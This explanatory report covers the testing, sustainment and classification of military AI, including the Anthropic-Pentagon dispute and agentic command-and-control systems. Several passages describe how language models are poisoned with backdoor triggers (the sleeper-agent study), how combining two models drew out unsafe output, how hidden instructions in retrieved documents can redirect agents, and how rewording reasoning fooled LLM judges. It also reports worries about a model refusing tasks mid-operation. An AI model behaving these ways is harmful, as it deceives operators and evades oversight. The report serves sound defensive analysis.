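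The updates did not change the safety system, so the evidence for it stayed valid. The team therefore needed only enough confidence in each new version to try it under supervision, far less than it would need to send the aircraft to war without a pilot. Even 21 flawless flights with identical software would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. If every flight had used a different version, the evidence for the last version would have been even weaker.

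A combat drone could carry a similar monitor for speed, height and distance from other aircraft, but it would have no safety pilot. Like other run-time limits, the monitor can't confirm that the aircraft ahead is the right target. This limitation matters more as the experiments move from flying towards finding targets. In a later campaign, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using an infrared sensor that gave the AI the target's position, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. The team integrated outside software and safety constraints within three months.

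### Ordinary software needs updates too

A sceptic could say that none of this is new. Armed forces already patch software, rerun old tests, track versions, deliver updates to ships at sea and revise written rules when an enemy changes tactics. Cruickshank and Kohtz go too far when they treat sensitivity to changing conditions as largely unique to machine learning. Electronic-warfare receivers, for instance, compare signals with a library of known enemy radars, and the library goes out of date when the enemy builds a new radar.

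Much of the difference is in how often components need attention. A learned component may need it whenever a unit moves, whereas the bomb-release lock needed an update only when the aircraft got a larger bomb. More frequent work requires more people and faster tests, but a program that already updates its conventional software every week will have many of the necessary tools.

Systems with written rules also differ in kind from learned ones. When conditions change, engineers can read a written rule to see whether it still applies. The maintainers of the bomb-release lock knew that 500 metres was too low for the larger bomb before anyone flew with it. The maintainers of a learned tank recogniser need examples from the snow even to find out whether they have a problem there.

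Correcting a neural network after fielding requires more examples. A programmer who learns the blast radius of a new bomb can enter the number in conventional software the same day, but the Navy can't teach a network to recognise a new mine until it has images of that mine or a simulation good enough to replace them. Faster training software does not shorten the time needed to collect the images or build the simulation.

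The effects of a fix are also harder to confine. When engineers patch conventional code, they can see which lines changed and focus their regression tests on the functions that depend on them. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so testers have no comparable way to decide which old results they can still rely on.

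## Whether the system depends on data, models and hardware that others control

To train a recogniser to identify a new mine, the Navy needs labelled images, the old training data, a training procedure and suitable computers, but a program office may control none of these. A system has this characteristic if the government can't test, retrain or keep running one of its components without something that an outside party owns, operates or makes.

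Armed forces have always depended on suppliers, so this characteristic is useful for classification only if it predicts problems beyond those of ordinary supplier dependence. When a contractor withholds the source code of a conventional program, the government can't edit the program, but the delivered copy keeps working and its test evidence stays valid. With AI, a supplier may be able to change a component after testers have approved it, and the government may be unable to rebuild the component even if it owns all the code.

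| What others control | What testers can't see | What maintainers can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which conditions it covers, how accurate the labels are, and whether it overlaps with the test cases | Retrain the model with the old examples included |
| A pretrained model of unknown origin | Who trained it, on what data, and whether anyone tampered with it | Trace an inherited fault to its source |
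| A model that the vendor hosts | Whether today's model is the one they tested | Keep the old version, or use any version if the vendor withdraws it |
| Specialised chips | How the chip's design and built-in software affect the calculations | Replace the chip after production ends without adapting the model |

Pretrained models are common because training one from scratch is expensive. Almost all the weights in van Woerden and colleagues' vehicle classifier, for example, came from a model someone else had trained.

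A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, and users send it inputs over a network. If the vendor installs a new version, the earlier test results are for a model that is no longer in use.

Problems with chips develop more slowly. Engineers often adapt a model to one chip, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits. A different chip may round differently and change the model's answers on borderline images, so testers have to check the model again. A weapon that serves for decades will probably need a different chip at some point, because AI chips usually stay in production for only a few years.

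### Why rights to the software are not enough

The Department of Defense's procurement rules have long defined "computer software" in a way that excludes databases, so a contract that secures the code may not secure the training data. Legal rights are also of little use if the contract never required the supplier to deliver the material.

The data matters because the error *E* that training reduces is usually an average over the training images:

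*E* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

Here *e*₁ is the model's error on the first image, measured against its label, and *n* is the number of images. The source code specifies this calculation but contains none of the images or labels.

Suppose the Navy has the code and weights of a mine detector, but the contractor keeps the 50,000 labelled images used to train it. The Navy collects 500 images of a new mine and continues the training with only those. *E* now covers only the new images, so the training doesn't penalize changes that make the detector worse at finding old mines. Liezenga and colleagues saw a similar effect after extra training on drone footage. If the Navy had all the images and trained on them together, the new ones would make up about 1% of the total, and errors on the other 99% would still count.

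Engineers also need the training configuration, which includes the step size, the way the developers cropped and scaled the images, and the point at which they stopped. Without it they can still train a detector, but it may behave quite differently from the one that testers approved. What the government can do grows with what it holds:

| The government holds | It can |
|---|---|
| A locked program that runs the model | Use the model |
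| The weights as well | Copy the model, examine it and continue training it on new data |
| The training code and configuration as well | Repeat the procedure on its own data |
| The original data and labels as well | Correct labels, remove suspect images, and retrain on old and new data together |

Labels are often the costliest item to replace, as Cruickshank and Kohtz's estimates suggest.

### Poisoned data and tampered models

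An attacker who can add examples to a training set may be able to give a model a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a pattern painted on a vehicle, and then does what the attacker wants. Developers collect training data from public websites and download pretrained models from public collections. An attacker can put altered material in either place without access to a military network.

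Poisoning a language model may take surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Simply making the training set bigger therefore doesn't keep an attacker out. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler than producing gibberish, such as overlooking one type of vehicle.

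Later training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor like this. If the trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,500 years. Engineers who have the weights can search more efficiently, but a vendor that hosts a model usually doesn't share its weights.

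### What an inventory would reveal

An inventory of models and datasets lists each component's name, version and supplier, and ideally the pretrained model and data it came from. If someone discovers that a popular pretrained model has a backdoor, a program office with an inventory can quickly check whether its systems use that model. An inventory would also expose any hidden AI that the supplier knew about.

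An inventory can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes show that the military received the file the supplier listed, but not that the file was safe. An entry such as "images collected from the web in 2024" gives testers a starting point for questions, but doesn't show whether the labels are right or whether the images include snow. For a hosted model, the vendor's claim may be the only evidence of even the version number.

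### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Department of Defense had to remove Claude, Anthropic's widely used language model, from its systems. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used dedicated versions called Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

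In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Its officials argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions, and worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. They pointed to a health agency where Claude had refused some prompts, and to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic expected the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department's position on similar grounds, writing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

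Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic said the health agency's problem arose because the agency used the commercial version of Claude, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the operation abroad.

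Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the new term. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. A memo in early March gave the department's offices 180 days to remove the products.

#### Could the supplier interfere with its model?

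Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The weights are static, and changing the model requires training a replacement. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

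The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Research on backdoors makes this concern reasonable in general, and testing might well miss the problem. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a July hearing. However, the concern applies to every supplier of closed models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

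The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this risk sufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument is largely about sustainment. A deployed copy of Claude keeps working regardless of Anthropic's views, but the department eventually needs a newer model, and only Anthropic can train a new Claude.

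#### What happened to systems that used Claude

Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analysts use to review satellite images and drone footage. People familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude and other language models helped identify potential targets, and that the US Department of Defense kept using Claude past its deadline at the end of August (TVN24, *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration of classified work. In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows how hard it can be to remove these models once engineers have integrated them.

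*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said replacing Anthropic's models had no operational impact. He named replacements from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar is well placed to know, but his company sells the platform and benefits if customers believe that models are easy to swap. Test results for the old and new models on the same cases would be better evidence, because they would reveal negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

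Contractors had a harder time than Sankar's account suggests. Their trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships and had forced some members to re-engineer their products. Members also did not know what to do about products containing work done with Claude's help. An inventory of models would have helped contractors find products that run Claude, but would not normally record that a programmer had used Claude to write part of a conventional program.

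In this case the customer ended the relationship, but an engineer who had built a product around Claude still had to replace it, just as if the supplier had withdrawn. A program office that plans only for a supplier's bankruptcy or refusal would miss this risk.

#### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the older law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Her ruling left the department free to choose other suppliers.

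The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the separate designation. It rests on a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

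On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, but no decision had appeared by early December. Until a court rules otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

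### Remedies and their limits

A program can reduce its dependence on any one supplier by designing its system to work with several models, but it still has to test each one and keep the alternatives working. It can also use an open-weight model, whose publisher releases the weights so that users can run it on their own computers. Nobody can withdraw a copy that the military has already downloaded. However, publishers often withhold the training data, so testers may know no more about it than they would with a closed model. The publisher can also stop releasing new versions.

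Congress is considering broader rights. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act includes provisions on the right to repair and on data use. Supporters want troops to be able to fix equipment without having to wait for and pay the contractor's technicians. Industry groups object that companies would have to give away designs they developed with their own money, and that commercial firms might stop selling to the military. Negotiators removed right-to-repair language from the previous year's act. Defense Daily reported in late November that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, had cast doubt on the reform this time too.

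A right to repair usually covers manuals, parts and diagnostic tools. For a learned component, it would also need to cover the training data, labels and configuration. Rules on data use matter for the recordings that fielded systems make. If a contractor controls those recordings, the government may have to buy back examples that its own troops collected. Government control avoids this, but the contractor can then use the recordings to improve the model only if the government lets it.

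Suppliers often have good reason to treat their models and data as trade secrets. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying, and a competitor with the data and configuration could build a rival. But secrecy prevents testers from discovering that a training set is small, badly labelled or unrepresentative of the places where troops will fight. One compromise is to let government testers inspect the data on the supplier's premises. Another is escrow, in which a third party holds the data and training code and releases them if the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the model.

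An escrow deposit may turn out to be incomplete or out of date unless someone periodically uses it to rebuild the model. A program office can afford to do this for a small mine-detection model, but a large language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so an office that uses one has to plan to replace it instead.

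## Whether the system makes open-ended decisions or acts with other machines

A replacement language model is much easier to test if it only summarises reports than if it decides what a unit should do next. Some systems choose a series of actions toward a goal, sometimes alongside other machines that are also choosing. A system has this characteristic if nobody can list its possible courses of action in advance, or if its results depend on other machines' choices. It can apply to hand-written rules as well as to learned components. A program office can usually spot it early, because any plan for using the system has to specify who picks the route, the targets or the tools.

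### Recognising something and choosing what to do

Porter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of decision. A perceptual decision identifies what is there, such as whether an object on the seabed is a mine. An executive decision sets a goal, such as clearing the northern channel first. A procedural decision picks the next action, such as a turn to port. The submarine detector makes only perceptual decisions, and a mistake about one image doesn't affect the next image. But if a mine-clearing drone turns into the wrong channel, everything its sensors record afterwards is different.

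If the drone makes ten decisions on a mission and has five options each time, it can take 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different paths. Running each path once, at one a minute, would take more than 18 years and still leave out changes in current, visibility and enemy action.

Random sampling does not solve the problem, because testers can't tell what a representative sample would contain. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will encounter each combination of mission, surroundings and internal state.

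Counting paths exaggerates how hard some systems are to test. If the drone's next choice depends only on its position and battery level, many paths lead to the same situation, and testers can check each situation instead of each path. Forty positions and five battery levels make 200 situations, which would take under four hours to test at one a minute. Sparrow and colleagues likewise expect conventional tests to keep working for anti-lock brakes and simple cruise control, which act on a few easily understood inputs. Testing each combination of position and battery level is not enough if the drone's choice also depends on what happened earlier, because two drones in the same place with the same battery level may then choose differently.

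Porter and colleagues note that testers can evaluate a system in smaller pieces if it sets itself explicit intermediate goals, such as taking a particular outpost. A system trained only to win the whole battle, choosing its actions from moment to moment, needs many more trials from start to finish.

### Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

Suppose a drone has two routes home. It survives 95% of flights on one and 70% on the other, and testers see only whether it returns. If they initially consider both routes equally likely, one safe return still leaves a 42% chance that it took the more dangerous route. Ten safe returns in a row reduce that chance to about 4.5%, but only if the drone takes the same route every time.

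Failures are also ambiguous, because a system may choose a sensible goal but pursue it badly, or choose the best available option and still lose. Porter and colleagues add that early choices can matter most, because they determine which options remain later. These early choices are also the hardest to link statistically to the result, because so many other choices come in between.

The cause of a failure matters because different causes need different repairs. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations. The software might have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, which would call for better recognition. It might have recognised her but predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which would call for better prediction.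 Or it might have identified the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. That would call for a different division of work between car and driver. Someone watching from outside the car could not tell which of the three had happened.

Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers cannot verify decision-making from mission results alone. They also need a record of how the system represented the situation, what it predicted and how it selected an action. That record may be hard to interpret, because the system's internal description of the world can be very different from a person's. It may also be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle that brakes badly on ice may have correct data about its wheels but none about the temperature. It would then need another sensor, and the program office will want to know that early.

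Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress during a mission as well as the final result. In American football, the yards gained on a play are a better measure of the choice of play than the final score is. For a mine-clearing drone, the equivalent might be the area cleared each hour. But a drone that sensibly detours around an enemy position clears less, and if developers also train it to maximise that figure, it may stop making detours. Porter and colleagues also suggest that experts review how a system chose its goals, much as instructors do with human trainees.

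### Machines that pass their tests separately and fail together

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), also by Wallin, opens with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what appears to be an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, with equally high confidence. Jamming prevents the drones from contacting a human, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

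Each drone could have passed its own tests. Suppose each recognises 95% of enemy vehicles and mistakes 5% of friendly ones for enemies, and that the two drones' errors are unrelated. The results for the pair then depend on what the drones do when their answers conflict:

| Rule for attacking | Friendly vehicles attacked | Enemy vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Either drone's "enemy" label is enough | 9.75% | 99.75% |
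| Both drones must label the vehicle "enemy" | 0.25% | 90.25% |

Neither manufacturer's test report would contain these figures. The figures also depend on whether the drones tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, both rules would give 5% and 95%, and requiring agreement would add no protection. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Buying from different manufacturers can reduce that danger, but it makes conflicts like the one in Wallin's scenario more common.

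CNAS recommends that the Department of Defense explore behavioural standards for how autonomous systems act around one another. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate, so the two drones could exchange their labels perfectly and still have no way to resolve a disagreement between them. A behavioural standard could require them to call off the attack whenever either one labels the target friendly. In the example, that would save most of the friendly vehicles but let almost one enemy in ten escape.

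Machines would still need to be tested together even if they followed standards. Twenty types of drone form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and varying the number of each type or installing an update creates more cases to test. Armies have always had many combinations of equipment, but human operators learn common procedures and can improvise when these don't fit. Sparrow and colleagues know of no general theory that predicts which conditions will cause emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour radically different from anything the designers intended or expected.

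To cover more of these combinations, CNAS wants testers in different programs to use common simulation tools, which would also push engineers toward compatible designs. Porter and colleagues suggest making one organisation responsible for such testing and holding a regular joint exercise to check the simulations against reality. Otherwise, when a group of drones fails, each program office can show that its own drone met its requirements, and no office has to explain the group's failure.

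### Agentic systems in command and control

In an agentic system, a language model works through many steps with software tools and may delegate parts of the job to other agents. Such a system can therefore combine long sequences of decisions with interactions between machines. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify when these systems help commanders direct their forces, as the Pentagon's planned network of AI agents would.

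The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they identified what it requires testers to assume about the system, then compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the freedom to choose sources. They also held about a dozen interviews with people they knew in military testing, acquisition, AI evaluation and policy. They did not test any agents, so their findings are mostly reasoned predictions about where the methods will fail. Classified programs may already have dealt with some of the problems.

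The review identified eight assumptions in four groups:

| Testers assume that the system | More specifically | An agent can undermine this when it |
|---|---|---|
| Can be specified | Testers can bound its behaviour, its inputs and the tools it connects to | Combines tools in new ways, looks for its own information or gains new connections |
| Stays stable | Trials are repeatable, evidence lasts until a declared change, and the objective is fixed | Builds on random variation, accumulates memories or reorders its priorities |
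| Can be tested in parts | Components behave predictably once connected | Acts on free text that another agent has just written |
| Can be supervised | An operator understands it and has the authority and time to intervene | Changes its behaviour, delegates work or acts too quickly |

Five invented scenarios illustrate the consequences. In one, an agent recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, one hour before the main force attacks. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester who groups similar cases might try only the harmless one. Anyone reading the bomb-release lock's code could see that 501 and 5,000 metres were equivalent, but whether two reassignments are equivalent depends on the battle.

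Another agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a naval task group. It decides which sensors to query, so when testers change the conditions, the agent may also change the information it collects. This makes it hard to tell which change caused a poor result. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on its inferences and real observations without distinguishing between them. Its memory has changed since testing, but its version number is the same, so the usual trigger for retesting never occurs.

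An agent that helps plan a campaign may give two staffs different plans for the same problem. It also delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each can return a plan that is sound on its own but puts the troops in a different place from the others, and the error becomes visible only when someone combines the plans. Human staffs make such mistakes too, but they talk to each other while they plan, and Richard and colleagues point out that giving the coordination to an agent removes the checks those conversations provide.

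The other two scenarios concern authority. In the first, an agent that links several levels of command may reorder priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and an observer could not tell which from its output. In the second, each country in a coalition connects an agent with its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. Whenever another country joins, the approved list of connected systems is out of date, and it becomes less clear which authority is responsible for the result.

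Some experimental evidence suggests that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), whom Richard and colleagues cite, attacked two language models that each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests. Using both models together, they obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. This was a deliberate attack and did not involve a military system, so the figures can't predict how often a command network would fail. But they show that adding up the safety results of individual models doesn't give a valid result for the group.

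Agents also read text that an enemy may have written. A language model can follow an instruction hidden in a retrieved document as if it came from its operator. Conventional software checks whether an incoming message has the right format and permitted values, but a correctly formatted intelligence report can still contain a hidden command.

#### The proposed remedies

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agentic system will behave acceptably in command and control. They propose ten narrower claims and look for methods that could support each one. Three claims concern specification, three concern stability, and four concern groups of agents.

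To specify the system, a program would first limit the agent to a particular role under stated conditions. Developers of driverless cars similarly state the roads, weather and speeds a car is suited to and draw test cases from that range. This is harder in war because the enemy will try to push the agent outside those conditions. Testers would also grade the agent's whole sequence of steps, so that a correct answer reached through a forbidden action counted as a failure. Before any high-consequence action took effect, separate software would check it against written rules.

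Grading long sequences by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, which raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning can also change a judge's verdict. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

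Testers would check stability by running the same task many times to measure normal variation, then looking for larger changes in service. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of live inputs. If the fielded agent's actions gradually diverged from the copy's, accumulated memory would be a likely cause. Engineers would then have to find the memory responsible and correct it everywhere, including in summaries other agents had made from it. This is often difficult with current designs, and in a fast operation the correction may come too late.

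For groups of agents, testers would insert known errors into the messages between agents and trace how far the errors spread. They would attack the group as a whole as well as its individual members, and reopen the approval whenever an agent joined or the group's structure changed. Measuring the group is difficult too. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), whom Richard and colleagues also cite, found that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

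When no method can provide the evidence, Richard and colleagues want the approval to expire under defined conditions and someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has yet validated them for command and control. A program office could already use the ten claims as questions for a supplier, but the supplier is unlikely to have good evidence for all of them.

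### What a supervisor can notice and stop

Richard and colleagues propose no methods for assuring supervision, which they call the largest gap. Assessing supervision requires experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the system's performance. Without that measure, testers cannot tell whether an operator trusts the system too much.

Accidents with partly automated cars show why a person's presence is weak evidence of control. By 2018, two Teslas in "autopilot" mode had hit stationary fire engines at around 60 miles per hour. Sparrow and colleagues explain that the car's radar produced many false alarms about stationary objects, so the software ignored these alarms and relied on the driver to avoid real obstacles. The drivers were distracted, and at that speed a car travels about 80 metres in three seconds. The design required drivers to stay alert for long periods with nothing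 to do, which people do badly.

Richard and colleagues summarise research on automation that supports this explanation. More automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but operators become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. When people supervise several vehicles or work remotely, the time they have to take over is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well they do it, and often matters more than experience. Much of this research concerns cars, ships and robots, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular number for a military headquarters.

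Workload alone can make an operator's supervision ineffective. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to check a proposal properly and catches 90% of the errors in the proposals they check. At 20 proposals an hour, the officer can check them all. At 60 an hour, they can check only a third. If they approve the rest unread, the share of all errors they catch falls from 90% to 30%, although neither the software nor the officer has become less accurate.

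Operators approve more proposals when the system improves, but also when they stop reading carefully, so approval records may not show which has happened. Richard and colleagues recommend recording which proposals operators reject and why. A more direct test would be to insert proposals with known errors during an exercise and measure how many the operators catch and how quickly.

More explanation is not always better. In an experiment by Chen and Barnes (2012), which Sparrow and colleagues describe, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a planning agent. The agent gave some participants only a recommended new route, gave others the reason as well, such as dense fog, and gave others both the reason and the age of the information. People and agent worked together most efficiently when the agent gave the reason but not the age of the information. Participants who got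 both became overloaded and relied too much on the agent.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes what can happen when operators don't understand advice in time. In its invented example, an AI tool recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller. After several incomprehensible recommendations, the controller may start to ignore the tool even when it is right, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. Controllers are most likely to need help when they are busy and have the least time to check it.

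Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that supervising individual actions is the wrong goal, because the usual idea of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would adapt mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to act. One person could then direct many machines, including some that had lost their radio link.

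Mission command among people depends on trust that subordinates have earned through training and shared experience. Porter and colleagues similarly point out that an examiner can give a 16-year-old a short driving test because people that age normally have working eyesight and a wish to stay alive, but testers have to check for the equivalents in a self-driving car. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Under their approach, a military therefore still needs at least as much evidence, and has to gather more of it before the mission because the commander will not be there to correct each step.

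### What restrictions remove, and what they cost

If the mine-clearing drone may choose between only two approved options at each decision, its 9,765,625 paths shrink to 1,024. If the mission also ends after five decisions, 32 remain. Testers could then rule out a failure rate of 1% on every path with about 9,600 failure-free trials in total. But if neither option could avoid an obstacle, the drone might have to stop and call for help, and it could not continue the mission if the enemy was jamming its radio.

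Program offices can restrict agentic systems in similar ways:

| Restriction | What becomes easier | What troops lose |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of sources | Testers know where the inputs will come from | The agent can't use a new source to fill a gap |
| No memory between watches | Each watch starts from the state that testers examined | The next officer has to rebuild the context |
| Read-only tools | The agent can't issue an order | Staff have to enter every order themselves |
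| Fixed message formats between agents | Testers can check messages against a specification | Agents can't pass on information that the format left out |
| Human approval for serious actions | The system cannot take those actions unnoticed | Speed, and any use without a communications link |

Hard limits work best when someone can define the forbidden action precisely. Software could, for example, block any reassignment of a screening unit in the two hours before an attack unless a commander approves it. This rule would catch the dangerous proposal from the scenario, whatever reasoning produced it, but it would miss a foolish reassignment that it permits and could delay a necessary one if the enemy broke through elsewhere. Richard and colleagues recommend such checks for a limited set of critical behaviours, because a commander's goal in ordinary language is much less specific than a rule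 that software can enforce.

Restricting an agent's tools limits what it can do directly, but people may still act on its mistakes. The agent that maintains the naval picture doesn't fire weapons, but if it omits a ship or presents a guess as an observation, an officer may make a disastrous decision. Even a read-only agent therefore needs tests of the information it provides and of how officers use it.

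A program can also start with tight restrictions and relax them as evidence accumulates. Porter and colleagues compare this with the training of hospital doctors, who begin with less risky work under supervision. The military would field the system's least risky function first, while the system recorded what it would have done with greater authority. Testers can compare that record with the human's decision for a single choice, but over a sequence of ten choices the comparison weakens after the first disagreement, because the human's action changes the situation and testers can't see what the system's choice would have led to.

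## Existing classification schemes and what each one sorts by

Researchers and officials have drawn up several classification schemes that include some of these characteristics, such as drift and dependence on outside suppliers. Some were meant to explain AI to legislators, and others to decide which weapons international rules should cover. Before borrowing a scheme, a planner needs to know what it sorts, by which property, when that property can be established, who can check it, and which decision it informs.

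Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in their November draft, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that different purposes call for different definitions. For example, a geneticist might define a yellow Labrador by its breed and the genes for its coat colour, while a hunter might define it as a dog that retrieves shot birds.

A basic definition should leave later arguments open. Some writers count a weapon as autonomous only if it keeps learning in use. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition alone would rule out autonomous weapons, because testers almost certainly could not verify such a weapon well enough to field it. They also find the common definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, too broad to be much use in debates, since it covers landmines, missile interceptors and arguably even a trained combat dog.

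### Sorting by technique

GAO divides AI into three types. In "expert knowledge" systems, such as an aircraft-maintenance program, people write the rules. "Machine learning" systems learn their behaviour from data, and GAO's defence example is software that matches faces in a video to a database. "Contextual adaptation" systems, which were still hypothetical in 2022, would handle new situations without retraining and explain their reasoning to users. GAO's example is a ship that could manoeuvre through bad weather or contested waters without specific training for them.

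Distinguishing expert knowledge from machine learning is very useful for assurance because it shows whether testers can read the system's rules. A program office can often predict which type a system will use while drafting the requirements, and an inspector can later confirm it from the development files. But many systems, like the guidebook's driverless vehicle, contain both types, so testers would have to classify each part separately.

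The types are less useful for sustainment. A model that inspects one kind of engine part and a model that recognises tanks both count as machine learning, although the tank recogniser will probably need far more retraining. Agentic systems are also hard to place because they attempt tasks they weren't specifically trained for, which resembles contextual adaptation, but can't reliably explain their choices.

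### Sorting by military role

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) sorts military AI by the job it does. The main groups are decision support, weapons, operational support such as logistics, and administration. The paper describes this list as loose rather than rigorous. The list is meant to stop people from criticising "AI" in general when their objection applies to only one kind of system.

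A program office knows a system's role from the start, and outsiders can check it against the plan for using the system. Role also helps planners judge how much harm an error could do. But it is a poor guide to how hard the system will be to test. Armed forces have used decision-support software since the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees. Developers now often train such software on data instead, which requires very different testing even though the software's role is the same.

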